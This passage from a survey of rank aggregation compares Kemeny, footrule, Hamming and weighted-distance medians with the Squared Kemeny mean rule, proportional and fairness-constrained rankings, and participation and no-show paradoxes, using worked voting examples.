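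For q = 2, squaring the distances before adding them gives Borda's rule, which returns abc here. But it also fails to elect the Condorcet winner in the earlier example with three abc ballots and two bca ballots. Aubin and colleagues don't settle what happens if one raises footrule distances to a power before adding them. The criterion still fails in Example 1, because the cab ballots remain equally far from abc and bac, and the other five still favour bac by 3 to 2.

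The footrule can even put a majority's first choice last. Suppose three voters submit abc, three submit acb and five submit bca, so that a is first on 6 of the 11 ballots. The footrule total is 26 for both abc and acb but 24 for bca, which is the only median. Since eight voters place c second, the total is smallest with c there. Candidates a and b then take first and last place, and they add 21 to the total if b is first but 23 if a is first. The Hamming median is also bca, but Kemeny's rule returns abc.

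### Raising the winner on a ballot

Monotonicity requires that a winner still win if a voter moves it up one place and changes nothing else. Aubin and colleagues show that the Hamming median violates this. Suppose two voters submit ABCDE, two submit DCABE and one submits EDCAB. The only Hamming median is ABCDE, which matches the ballots in 13 places in total, so A wins. If the fifth voter then moves A from fourth to third, ahead of C, ABCDE matches in only 12 places, because that ballot no longer has C third. DCABE now matches in 13, because both it and the changed ballot have A third, so D wins instead.

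Aubin and colleagues prove that the footrule is monotonic by a parity argument. The footrule distance between two rankings is always even, so the total distance to the votes is at least 2 above the minimum for every ranking that is not a median. Moving the winner up one place in one vote changes any ranking's total by at most 2, and it never raises the total of a ranking that has the winner first. So if every median had the winner first, at least one of them remains a median.

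However, other rankings may reach the same total, so the winner can end up in a tie. Suppose two voters submit abc, one submits cab and one submits cba. The only footrule median is abc, with a total of 8. If the last voter moves a above b and submits cab, the rankings abc, acb and cab all have a total of 8, so raising a on one ballot has turned its outright win into a tie with c.

Aubin and colleagues reach no conclusion on monotonicity for the Kendall tau and Cayley distances or for Minkowski distances with q above 1. For Kendall tau, the update monotonicity that Can and Storcken proved settles the question, because moving the winner up one place on a ballot reverses only a pair on which that ballot disagreed with every median that ranks the winner first.

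### How far the footrule can stray from Kemeny's rule

Let K be the Kendall tau distance between two rankings and F the footrule distance. Diaconis and Graham proved in 1977 that K ≤ F ≤ 2K. The upper bound holds because swapping two neighbours moves each by one place and so changes the footrule by at most 2.

For the lower bound, suppose x is above y in r but below y in s. If r(y) ≤ s(x), then y's place in r is one of the places that x drops through between r and s. Otherwise, x's place in s is one of the places that y climbs through. Only one candidate holds each place in a ranking, so a candidate that moves k places can account for at most k reversed pairs in this way. The number of reversed pairs, K, is therefore at most the total movement, F.

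It follows that a footrule median f has at most twice the smallest possible Kendall total. If k is a Kemeny median, then

Kendall total of f ≤ footrule total of f ≤ footrule total of k ≤ 2 · Kendall total of k.

The actual ratio can be much lower. In Example 1, the Kendall totals are 8 for the footrule median and 7 for the Kemeny median. But rankings with similar totals can be very different. In the case with eleven voters, bca has a Kendall total of 15 and the minimum is 13, yet candidate a moves from first place to last.

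### Distances that give more weight to the top

The Kendall tau distance, the footrule and Borda's measure give the same weight to swapping the top two candidates as to swapping the bottom two. This is unsuitable for search results, because few users look at the lower ones. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, add weights for position and item relevance to both the footrule and Kendall tau, and show that a version of the Diaconis–Graham inequality still holds.

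Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, derive a weighted Kendall distance by relaxing Kemeny's betweenness axiom. Kemeny required the distance from r to t to equal the distance from r to s plus the distance from s to t for every ranking s between them. The relaxed axiom requires this only for at least one such s, other than r and t, whenever r and t disagree on more than one pair. The resulting distances give a weight wᵢ to exchanging the candidates in positions i and i + 1, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any sequence of exchanges that turns one into the other. If the weights start at 1 and fall by a tenth at each position, exchanging the top two cities in a list of the best places to live adds 1, while exchanging the fourth and fifth adds about 0.73.

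If the swap weights never increase down the list and are not all zero, a candidate who is first on more than half of the ballots is first in every median. To prove this, Farnoud and colleagues take a ranking in which this candidate, a, is not first and move a to the top. The minimum-weight sequence of swaps from the old ranking to any ballot with a first begins with this move, so the distance to each of those ballots falls by the full weight of the move. The distance to every other ballot rises by at most the same amount, and there are fewer of those ballots, so the total distance falls.

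The footrule lacks this property, as the case with eleven voters shows. Borda's rule also lacks it, even with different points. If first, second and third place earn s₁ > s₂ > s₃ points, and every voter submits either abc or bca, with abc ahead by one vote, then b wins whenever the number of voters exceeds (2s₁ − s₂ − s₃) / (s₂ − s₃). With Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points, b wins when there are more than three voters.

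The stronger Condorcet criterion fails under the weighted distances. For example, Farnoud and colleagues give these five ballots over candidates 1 to 5: 41253, 42135, 14523, 23154 and 53124. Candidate 1 beats each of the others, but when each weight is two-thirds of the previous one, the median is 41253, which ranks candidate 4 first.

With three candidates, a voter who puts a or b first counts with weight w₁ in the choice between abc and bac, but a voter who puts c first counts only with weight w₂. In Example 1, the three bac ballots outweigh the two abc ballots by w₁, while the two cab voters add 2w₂ in favour of abc. The median is therefore abc if w₁ is less than 2w₂ and bac if it is greater. Whenever w₁ is greater than w₂, the criterion fails on some profile, because a narrow majority for a over b can include so many voters with c first that it has less total weight than the minority.

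*On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (2024) gives an axiomatic basis for a broader class of distances that includes Kendall tau and its setwise versions, such as the distance behind the 3-wise rule. Some distances in this class therefore have medians that always elect a Condorcet winner, and others do not.

### A geometric picture of Borda and Kemeny

Borda's and Kemeny's rules are both what Lahaie and Shah, following earlier work by Zwicker, call mean proximity rules in *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting*. Such a rule represents each ranking as a point in space, averages the points of the ballots and returns the ranking whose point is nearest to the average. Equivalently, it returns the ranking whose point has the smallest total squared straight-line distance to the ballots' points.

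For Borda's rule, each ranking is a point whose coordinates are the positions of the candidates, so abc is (1, 2, 3) and bac is (2, 1, 3). The squared straight-line distance between two points is the squared Spearman measure. With three candidates, the six points form a regular hexagon.

Kemeny's rule uses one coordinate for each pair of candidates, set to +1 or −1 depending on which of the two ranks higher. Each pair that two rankings order differently adds 2² = 4 to the squared distance between them, so the total squared distance is four times the total Kendall distance. Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, therefore observes that Kemeny's rule, usually described as a median method, is also a mean method in this sense. It still differs from the mean ranking, which squares the number of disagreements with each voter before summing.

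The footrule can also be written as a squared straight-line distance. Let each ranking be a point with one coordinate for every candidate x and every k, equal to 1 if x is among the top k and 0 otherwise. Two rankings r and s then differ in exactly |r(x) − s(x)| of the coordinates for x, so the squared distance between their points is the sum of |r(x) − s(x)| over all candidates, which is the footrule distance.

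With three candidates, Kemeny's rule represents the six rankings as corners of a cube. The coordinates stand for "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a", with 1 for true and −1 for false. The remaining two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), are the two possible cycles. Projecting the cube along the line between these two corners turns the other six into Borda's hexagon. Borda's rule, unlike Kemeny's, therefore ignores how far the ballots lean towards a cycle.

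## The case for sharing influence: mean rankings and group guarantees

Under any median rule with a true metric, a ranking with 51% of the weight is the outcome, and the other 49% has no effect. Lederer and colleagues object to this because a user who combines several hotel criteria wants a ranking in which good reviews can offset a high price. Borda's rule does not reliably solve the problem. With 51% of the weight on abc and 49% on cba, a averages 1.02 points, b 1 and c 0.98, so the outcome is again abc.

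### Squaring the distances

Young and Levenglick rejected the mean ranking because it violates the Condorcet criterion, and it attracted little attention until Lederer and colleagues revived it in 2024 as the Squared Kemeny rule.

In Example 2, three voters submit abc and two submit bca.

| Ranking | Distance from abc | Distance from bca | Sum of distances | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
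| abc | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| bac | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| bca | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| acb | 1 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| cab | 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| cba | 3 | 1 | 11 | 29 |

With three abc ballots and two bca ballots, Kemeny's rule returns abc, while the mean ranking, which minimizes the total squared distance to the ballots, is bac. Moving the outcome one swap closer to a ballot at distance d lowers that ballot's squared distance by d² − (d − 1)² = 2d − 1, so distant ballots influence the mean more than near ones. Moving from abc to bac adds 1 to the total for each abc ballot but subtracts 3 for each bca ballot, a net decrease of 3.

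Borda's rule also returns bac, although a is the Condorcet winner. A supporter of the mean can reply that two of the five voters put a last, while nobody puts b below second place.

Squaring the distances also favours outcomes that treat voters evenly. If μ is the average distance from the outcome to the ballots and σ is the standard deviation of those distances, the average squared distance is μ² + σ². Kemeny's rule minimises μ alone. *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues, 2014) argues that a group should consider both numbers. In its example, half of the voters submit abcd and half submit dcba. Every ranking has the same μ, but σ is zero only for the six rankings that are three swaps from both ballots. If a few more voters turn out on one side, the mean rankings are still these six, but Kemeny's rule returns that side's ballot, so chance differences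 in turnout can reverse the whole outcome.

Contucci and colleagues also studied ratings of five jokes by 24,921 people. Copeland's rule and two other pairwise methods all returned the order EDCBA. Compared with that order, DEBAC had an 11% lower σ and only a 1.4% higher μ.

### Proportional shares between two rankings

The mean behaves most simply when only two rankings have any weight. Suppose they disagree on d pairs, and the first has weight w. A ranking that lies between them, k swaps from the first, has an average squared distance of

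w · k² + (1 − w) · (d − k)²,

which is smallest at k = (1 − w)d. Since k must be a whole number, the mean rankings are those with k nearest to (1 − w)d. Lederer and colleagues call this property two-rankings proportionality. In Example 2, the ballots disagree on two pairs, and 40% of 2 is 0.8, so the outcome is one swap from abc.

Lederer and colleagues prove a counterpart to Young and Levenglick's theorem, showing that the Squared Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, continuity and two-rankings proportionality. They do not know whether neutrality and continuity are necessary for this result.

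The square follows from the proportionality condition. Suppose a rule assigns a cost c(s, r) to each ballot s and outcome r, with c(s, s) = 0, and returns the rankings with the lowest weighted total. Let r be at distance d from s, and let r′ be one swap closer to s. Give s the weight 1/(2d) and r the rest. The proportional outcome is then half a swap away from r, so r and r′ must tie, which means that

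c(s, r) = c(s, r′) + (2d − 1) · c(r, r′).

Lederer and colleagues show that c(r, r′) is the same for all pairs of neighbouring rankings. Successive swaps away from s therefore add penalties proportional to 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the total after d swaps is proportional to d².

The same averaging works for more than two rankings if they lie along one path on which each pair of candidates changes order at most once. In one example, the path runs from abcde to its reversal edcba, ten swaps away. The ballots abcde (step 0), bcade (step 2) and edcba (step 10) each have weight 30%, and bcdea (step 4) has 10%. The average step is 4, so the mean is bcdea. The median step is 2, and Kemeny's rule returns bcade.

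Lederer and colleagues also prove that the mean ranking is Pareto efficient: no other ranking is at least as close to every ballot and closer to at least one. Such a ranking would have a lower sum of squared distances. It would also have a lower sum of distances, so Kemeny's rule is efficient too, and efficiency is not a reason to prefer either rule.

### How far the outcome can stray from a ranking

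With many different ballots, the mean gives a weaker guarantee. Lederer and colleagues prove that the mean is at most √((1 − w)/w) · M swaps from any ranking s with weight w, where M is the number of pairs of candidates. The average squared distance from s to the ballots is at most (1 − w)M². If the mean is d swaps from s, its own average is at least w · d². The mean minimizes this average, so w · d² is at most (1 − w)M², which gives the bound.

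At w = 80% the bound is half of all pairs, and at 90% it is a third. At 50% or below it is at least M, the total number of pairs, so it guarantees nothing. Under Kemeny's rule, the outcome can be the exact reverse of s when w is below one half, and it is s itself when w is above one half. Exact calculations for six candidates show that the mean does better than its bound. Its worst-case distance from s falls roughly linearly as w increases, except when w is small, and the mean can still be the exact reverse of a ranking with about 17% of the weight.

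Lederer and colleagues also bound the mean ranking's average distance to any group of voters, however varied their ballots. With many candidates, the squared distance from a ballot to an outcome averages about M²/4 over all possible outcomes. The mean ranking's average squared distance to the ballots is no larger, so its average distance to a group with a share w of the weight is at most about M/(2√w).

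### Hotels, cities and simulated voters

Lederer and colleagues ranked six hotels in New Haven by price and by user score. The two rankings disagree on ten pairs of hotels, so shifting 10 percentage points of weight from one ranking to the other changes the mean ranking by one swap. The cheapest hotel, which has the worst score, ranks third when price has 60% of the weight and fourth when it has 50%.

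Combining rankings avoids having to choose a common scale for prices, which run into the hundreds, and user scores, which go up to ten. Rankings are also less sensitive to extreme values, though averaging the prices and scores themselves would preserve more information.

Their other example ranks 25 cities by income per person (40%), air quality (30%) and sunshine (30%). No criterion has a majority of the weight, yet Kemeny's top five are the five richest cities, including Zurich and Dublin, which are among the five least sunny. The mean drops Zurich from third to tenth and Dublin from fourth to eleventh, and it raises Dubai from eleventh to fifth. Lederer and colleagues consider the mean's top five more representative. However, Dublin is above Dubai in both income and air quality, so the mean reverses an order supported by 70% of the weight. Dubai benefits from being first for sunshine,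 where Dublin is last.

In simulations, Lederer and colleagues placed ten candidates and 40 voters at random points on a plane, and each voter ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest. With 30 voters clustered in one corner and 10 in the opposite corner, Kemeny's outcomes were typical of rankings from the larger cluster, while the mean rankings were between those of the two clusters. In another simulation, 55% of ballots were noisy copies of one ranking and 45% were noisy copies of its reverse. Kemeny's rule returned the first ranking when the noise was equal, but the reverse when the smaller group's ballots were much less noisy. The mean ranking was between the two in both cases.

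Lederer and colleagues also measured the average distance to the worst-off group of each size, in profiles with eight candidates and 50 ballots. Kemeny's rule did slightly better for groups that included nearly the whole electorate, and the mean did better for groups smaller than about 80% of it. On real rankings of breakfast foods and countries, the two rules gave similar results. The choice between them therefore matters most when opinion is polarised.

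### Rules that guarantee each ranking its share

Full proportionality would require a ranking with weight w to agree with the outcome on at least w · M of the M pairs, rounded down. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, shows that the mean can badly violate this requirement. In the smallest example, abcde has 10% of the weight, and aedcb, bedca and cdeba have 30% each. There are ten pairs, so abcde should agree with the outcome on at least one, but the only mean ranking is its exact reverse, edcba. Swapping b and a at the bottom would create one agreement with abcde, but it would raise the average squared distance from 20.2 to 20.4 because it moves the outcome away from bedca and cdeba.

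Lederer's remedy, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, gives each ranking a budget of w · M and fills the outcome from the top. Each round works as follows:

1. Calculate Borda scores among the remaining candidates, with each ballot weighted by its remaining budget.
2. Place the highest scorer next. Its cost is the number of candidates still below it.
3. Charge each ballot in proportion to the points that it gave this candidate, up to its remaining budget.

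For example, suppose abcde has weight 60% and deacb 40%, so the budgets are 6 and 4. Candidate a wins the first round with 6 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 32 points, and the rule deducts a total of 4 from the budgets, split 3 and 1, which leaves 3 in each. Candidate d wins the next round with 12 points, and the deductions are 0.75 and 2.25. The final ranking is adbec, which agrees with abcde on seven pairs and with deacb on six, more than their proportional shares of six and four. In the example where the mean fails, the rule returns edacb or ecabd, depending on how it breaks a tie, and these agree with abcde on two and four pairs respectively.

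A ballot never spends more than the number of pairs it gains, so a ballot that gained at least one pair fewer than it deserved would have at least 1 left in its budget. This cannot happen because the unspent budgets add up to at most 3/4, so the guarantee holds.

Lederer also proves that any group with a share w of the weight agrees with the outcome on at least wM/4 − 3/16 pairs on average. This guarantees even small groups some agreement, whereas the corresponding bound for the mean guarantees nothing to groups below 25%. With many candidates, the mean's bound is stronger for groups above roughly 29%. For the whole electorate, it guarantees agreement on about half of the pairs, while Lederer's bound guarantees about a quarter.

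The Proportional Sequential Borda rule can still give groups less than their proportional share. In an example with 26 candidates, four rankings have enough combined weight for a share of 293 pairs, but only 292 of the outcome's pairs appear in any of the four. Lederer's Flow-adjusting Borda rule corrects this by deducting weight from ballots separately for each pair.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) considers the squared Kendall tau objective for a related task, choosing one linear scoring formula to rank each new batch of items.

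### Proportional shares at the top of the list

Lederer acknowledges that counting pairs ignores the greater value of the top places. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, instead require every top segment of the outcome to be proportional. If more than a share ℓ/(k + 1) of the voters rank the same set of candidates above all others, the top k must include at least ℓ members of that set, or the whole set if it has fewer than ℓ. This is the Droop version of proportionality for solid coalitions.

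In Example 2, this condition agrees with Kemeny's rule and not with the mean. More than half of the voters put a first, so a must come first. More than a third put b first, so b must be in the top two, which leaves only the ranking abc. Under this condition, any candidate that a majority of voters put first comes first.

The single transferable vote, which several countries use to elect legislatures, satisfies the condition for any fixed number of seats. But it does not produce a ranking, because adding a seat can make an earlier winner lose. Aziz and colleagues show how to use it to build a ranking from the bottom up. Their method holds an election for m − 1 seats among m candidates, ranks the loser last, removes that candidate and repeats. They also propose a more direct method, the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which adds one candidate at a time, each from the most under-represented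 group.

No ranking can satisfy every reasonable demand of this kind. Suppose four equal groups of voters each have their own favourite, and all put d second. If only two places are available, it seems fair that any half of the voters who agree on d should have one of their top two choices selected. Without d, at least two groups, or half the voters, would get neither of their top two choices, so d must be in the top two. But with four places, each group deserves its own favourite, which would put d outside the top four.

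With six candidates (15 pairs), the table gives the largest number of pairs on which the outcome can disagree with a ranking. The figures for Kemeny's rule are exact. The others are upper bounds from the theorems above and, for the Droop condition, from a theorem by Aziz and colleagues.

| Weight of the ranking | Kemeny's rule | Mean ranking | Droop condition | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
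| 20% | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 40% | 15 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| 60% | 0 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 80% | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

### Quotas for groups of candidates

All these guarantees concern the people or criteria that supply the rankings. Other researchers seek fairness to the candidates, who may belong to labelled groups such as women and men, because the rankings supplied may reflect prejudice or past exclusion. *Fair Rank Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Spain, where by law 40% of the candidates in large voting districts must be women.

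Caitlin Kuhlman and Elke Rundensteiner began the study of fair rank aggregation in 2020 with two groups and a criterion called pairwise parity. It requires each group to rank higher in about half of the pairs that have one member from each group. Pairwise parity does not guarantee each group a share of the top places. In the ranking yyxxxxyy, each group wins 8 of the 16 mixed pairs, but group y holds the top two places.

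Later work therefore uses quotas. Each group has a minimum share α and a maximum share β, and the top k places must contain at least αk of its members, rounded down, and at most βk, rounded up. In 2022, Dong Wei and colleagues required each group's share of the top places to match its share of all candidates. Chakraborty and colleagues allowed any minimum and maximum, any number of groups, and quotas at regular intervals down the list. The 2022 conference version of their paper claimed a stricter form of the quotas, but some of the technical claims behind it were wrong.

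To find the fair ranking closest to a given one, they use the fact that candidates from the same group can keep their original order. If two of them are out of order, exchanging them reduces the Kendall tau distance and does not affect any quota. For a single quota on the top k places, the distance is

(sum of the original positions of the chosen k candidates) − k(k + 1)/2.

The best choice is therefore the fair set with the smallest sum of positions. A simple method finds it by going down the original ranking and accepting each candidate unless doing so would make the quotas impossible to meet. It then lists the accepted candidates, followed by the others, each group in its original order.

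Ando and Yokoi (2026) prove in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* that this greedy method also works for several top segments at once and for more complicated rules, such as quotas for groups within groups. It selects a set for each segment, and each set contains the one before it. Nigam, Springael and Sörensen (2026) return to pairwise parity in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* and allow ties, because breaking them arbitrarily could favour one group.

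Suppose a and b belong to one group and c and d to another, and the top two places must include one member of each. If every voter submits abcd, the method accepts a, rejects b and accepts c, so the outcome is acbd. Because of the quota, c ranks above b even though every voter prefers b to c, which violates Pareto dominance, the majority principle and the majority-ballot property.

The quota has also overridden neutrality. If every voter instead submits acbd, the quota is already met, and the outcome is acbd again. The two profiles differ only in that b and c are swapped, so neutrality would require the outcomes to differ by the same swap. This violation is deliberate, since a quota exists to treat candidates differently according to their group. Neutrality still holds for any renaming that keeps each candidate in the same group, and unanimous preferences between members of one group are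 still respected. Anonymity and reinforcement also hold, because their proofs work for any fixed set of permitted outcomes.

With several different ballots, *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint* (2025) defines the fair consensus as the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance among those that meet the quotas. Taking the Kemeny ranking and then moving to the closest fair ranking can give a larger total. Suppose three voters submit abcd and two submit adbc. Kemeny's rule returns abcd, and the closest fair ranking to it is acbd, with a total distance of 9 from the ballots. But adbc also meets the quota, and its total is only 6. It keeps b above c, as all five voters prefer, and instead reverses the 3-to-2 majorities for b over d and c over d.

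Finding the best fair ranking is hard in general, even for two ballots, as Ando and Yokoi prove. Chakraborty and colleagues give a simple approximation that finds the closest fair ranking to each ballot and keeps the one with the lowest total distance to all the ballots. This total is at most three times that of the best fair ranking. To see why, let f be the best fair ranking, s the ballot nearest to f, and s′ the closest fair ranking to s. Since f is also fair, s′ is within d(s, f) of s, and so within 2 · d(s, f) of f. Every ballot t is at least as far from f as s is, so s′ is within 3 · d(t, f) of t. Ando and Yokoi reduce the factor to just above 2 for one segment and to 2.881 for several.

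Whether overriding a unanimous preference is acceptable depends on why the voters agree. If they share a prejudice, their agreement is weak evidence that b is better than c. If they have judged the candidates fairly, the quota needs a different justification, such as the value of representing both groups.

### When the majority should decide

Supporters of majority rule can accept that hotel criteria should be blended and still reject the mean for elections, because first place cannot be shared. In Example 2, the mean ranks b first because it is the favourite of two voters, although three voters prefer a to every other candidate. In a vote between the two, a would beat b. Lederer and colleagues agree that majority rule is desirable in some elections.

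They also recommend Kemeny's rule when the rankings are noisy estimates of a true order. Under Mallows' model with p = 0.6, the ballots of Example 2 make abc 1.5 times as likely to be the true ranking as bac. The two bca ballots would then be less accurate guesses, whereas the mean treats them as interests that deserve a share of the outcome.

Whether a hiring committee should rank applicants proportionally depends on why its members disagree. Lederer and colleagues suggest a proportional ranking because the department has diverse interests and nobody knows who will accept an offer. That is a good argument if the members disagree because they need colleagues in different fields. If they all want the best teacher but disagree about who that is, the committee should instead prefer the ranking that is most likely to be correct.

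## When voters or candidates are added or removed

The voters and candidates have so far been fixed, but in practice a ballot can arrive late, two committees can pool their votes, or an applicant can withdraw after the committee has ranked everyone. When voters are added, Kemeny's rule works well if the group considers the whole ranking, but less well if it considers only the winner. Adding or removing candidates causes problems for every median rule, though less so for Kemeny's rule.

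### Two electorates with the same winner

In Example 3, four voters submit the ranking abc, three submit bca and two submit cab. Here a beats b by 6 to 3, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. Kemeny's rule overturns the smallest of these majorities and returns abc.

One electorate consists of two copies of Example 3, so it has 18 voters and its Kemeny ranking is again abc. A second has 11 voters, six with the ballot acb and five with cab. In the second, a beats c by 6 to 5 and beats b by 11 to 0, and the Kemeny ranking is acb. Both rankings put a first. When the electorates are merged, however, c beats both a and b by 15 to 14 among the 29 voters, and the Kemeny ranking is cab.

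This violates reinforcement for winners, which requires that if two electorates share some winners, the merged electorate elects exactly the shared winners. It does not violate the reinforcement property that every median rule has, because the two electorates returned different rankings. Young and Levenglick point out that neither property implies the other.

The two electorates chose a for different reasons. In the first, a majority preferred c to a, but b's large majority over c kept c from ranking first. In the second, everyone preferred c to b. Merging the two removed that obstacle and left a narrow majority for c over a.

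Young and Levenglick give a short proof that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has this defect. It starts with any profile of n voters in which each candidate loses to some other candidate, as in Condorcet's cycle. The rule elects some candidate x, possibly tied with others, and some candidate y beats x by a margin of k.

1. Let the first electorate be two copies of this profile. By reinforcement, x is still a winner.
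2. Let the second electorate have n + k voters who put x first and y second, and n voters who put y first and x second. All of them list the other candidates below in the same order. Here x is the Condorcet winner, so the rule elects x alone.
3. Reinforcement for winners now requires the merged electorate to elect x alone.
4. But in the merged electorate, y beats x by 2k − k = k votes. It also beats every other candidate, because all 2n + k voters in the second electorate prefer y to that candidate and at most 2n voters in the first disagree. So y is the Condorcet winner, and the rule has to elect y.

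Condorcet's cycle has n = 3 and k = 1, so the argument needs only 13 voters. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to show that with three candidates the conflict is unavoidable from eight voters on. With up to seven, a group can avoid it by electing a maximin winner (a candidate whose worst pairwise result is best) and breaking ties suitably. For three candidates, the maximin winners are also the candidates that come first in some Kemeny ranking, so Kemeny's rule with the same tie-breaking also avoids the conflict with up to seven voters.

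Positional rules such as Borda's and plurality avoid the problem because each candidate's points add up across electorates. Young and Levenglick cite a theorem that these are the only anonymous and neutral rules for choosing winners that avoid it, counting those that break ties with a second set of points. Borda's rule gives a 37 points from the 29 voters, c 30 and b 20, so it elects a, although 15 of the 29 prefer c to a. A group that wants only a winner has to choose between the two principles.

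### Voters who do better by staying at home

Participation requires that no voter gets a worse winner by voting than by abstaining. A violation is called a no-show paradox. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn described it in 1983 for the single transferable vote, and Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, extended it to Condorcet rules. Some Condorcet rules satisfy participation with up to three candidates, but none does with four or more candidates and at least 25 voters.

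Under Kemeny's rule, voters can help to elect the candidate they like least. Suppose 17 voters rank four candidates. Four submit abcd, four bcda, four cdab and five dabc. Majorities of 13 to 4 prefer a to b, b to c and d to a, and a majority of 12 to 5 prefers c to d. The only Kemeny ranking is dabc, which overturns the 12-to-5 majority, so d wins. Without the four abcd voters, the only Kemeny ranking would be cdab, and c, whom they prefer to d, would win.

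If those four stay at home, the ranking dabc contradicts two majorities of 8 to 5, for c over d and for c over a, whose margins add up to 6. The ranking cdab contradicts only the 9-to-4 majority for b over c, whose margin is 5. Kemeny's rule now returns cdab, so the winner is c, which the four absent voters prefer to d.

Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, prove that under Kemeny's rule a single voter can gain by abstaining, even with only four voters. Suppose one voter submits each of the ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. These four rankings tie under Kemeny's rule, so a tie-break must choose the winner. If it picks d, the abcd voter would have done better to abstain, because the other three ballots have the single Kemeny ranking cdab, and that voter prefers c to d. The ballots are rotations of one another, so whichever candidate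 wins, the voter who ranks that candidate last would have done better to abstain.

Brandt, Geist and Peters also computed exact limits for other rules. The table shows the smallest number of voters at which each kind of rule must violate participation when there are four candidates. The violations remain with more candidates, since the extra ones can go at the bottom of every ballot. The last two rows concern rules that can return several tied winners. An optimistic voter compares two sets of winners by the best candidate in each, and a pessimistic voter by the worst.

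| Rule | Smallest electorate with an unavoidable paradox |
|---|---|
| Kemeny winner, any tie-break | 4 |
| Maximin winner, any tie-break | 7 |
| Any Condorcet rule with a single winner | 12 |
| Any Condorcet rule with ties, pessimistic voters | 14 |
| Any Condorcet rule with ties, optimistic voters | 17 |

The computer found the proof for 12 voters, but it is short enough to check by hand. It starts with ten voters: two submit abdc, two dcab, three bdca and three cabd. Swapping a with d and b with c leaves this profile unchanged, so we can assume that the winner is a or b, because the argument for c or d is the same with the names swapped. If the rule satisfies participation and two abcd voters join, the winner must still be a or b, because otherwise one of the new voters would have done better by not voting.

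- **If a wins**, let two bdca voters leave. They rank a last, so a must still win, or they would gain by leaving. Then let one acdb voter join. She ranks a first, so a must win again. But c now beats each of the others by 6 to 5.
- **If b wins**, let one dcab voter leave, who ranks b last, and then two cabd voters. The new winner must be b or d, since the cabd voters cannot gain by leaving.
  - If it is b, let two badc voters join. Candidate b must still win, but a now beats b and c by 6 to 5 and d by 7 to 4.
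  - If it is d, let one abcd voter leave and three dcba voters join. Candidate d must still win, but b now beats a and c by 6 to 5 and d by 7 to 4.

In every case a Condorcet winner loses. With up to 11 voters and four candidates, the solver found a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation. The rule is a table that assigns a winner to each of about 1.2 million patterns of majority margins, and it picks a Kemeny winner in 98% of them. A committee of 11 could use the table, but it would be hard to explain to the members why a candidate won.

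Moulin showed that with three candidates, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation. Kemeny's rule therefore does too when used only to pick a winner. Brandt, Dong and Peters prove that every Condorcet rule that satisfies participation for three candidates must choose among the maximin winners, if doubling every ballot doesn't change the rule's result.

In the case with 17 voters, ballots that put d last made d win. This is worse than an ordinary no-show paradox, in which the harm may come from how a ballot ranks the candidates in the middle. In the opposite paradox, a ballot that puts a candidate first makes that candidate lose. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (2014) shows that every Condorcet rule produces both paradoxes when there are at least four candidates and ballots may contain ties. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser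 criteria with positive involvement* (2026) shows that no rule can always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, never elect a Condorcet loser, never make a candidate lose because of a ballot that puts them first, and satisfy resolvability, which roughly requires that a few extra ballots can always break a tie for first place.

### Participation when the whole ranking counts

When the four abcd voters vote, their last choice, d, wins, but the full ranking is dabc, which is three swaps from their ballot. If they stay home, the ranking is cdab, which is four swaps away. So if they care about the whole ranking and measure it by Kendall tau distance, they do better by voting.

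Lederer and colleagues define participation for rankings. Suppose r is an outcome for some group of voters, and new voters join whose ballots are all at least as close to r as to another ranking s, with at least one strictly closer to r. Then s must not be an outcome for the enlarged group. They prove that the mean ranking satisfies this condition, and their argument also covers the median, for any electorate. Before the new voters join, the total distance from the ballots to r is no higher than the total distance to s. The new ballots add less to the total for r than to the total for s, so s ends up with a higher total and cannot be an outcome.

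The proof uses only the fact that total distance is a sum over voters, so participation holds for any distance, including the footrule, as long as voters judge rankings by that same distance. Participation is therefore a weak reason to prefer one median to another, but it does answer the no-show objection for groups that need a full ranking.

The answer depends on whether voters care about the whole ranking or only the winner. A hiring committee that will make offers down its list until someone accepts has reason to care about every place. In a presidential election, the order of the losers has no consequences, so a voter who ranks the candidates abcd and whose ballot helped elect d gains little from having b placed above c.

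### When a candidate withdraws

Suppose b withdraws from Example 3 and nobody changes their mind about a and c. Four voters now submit ac and five submit ca. Kemeny's rule now ranks c above a, although it ranked a above c when b was a candidate.

Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's order of two candidates to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Kemeny's rule fails this condition, as we should expect, because Arrow's theorem shows that only dictatorships can satisfy it and also respect unanimous preferences.

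Using another distance does not help either. With two candidates, a median under any of the five distances, squared or not, is the majority's choice. In Example 3, each candidate loses a pairwise vote to one of the others. Whichever candidate wins, if the one it beats pairwise withdraws, only the opponent that a majority prefers to the winner remains. Any rule that decides every two-candidate contest by majority must therefore sometimes change its winner when a loser withdraws.

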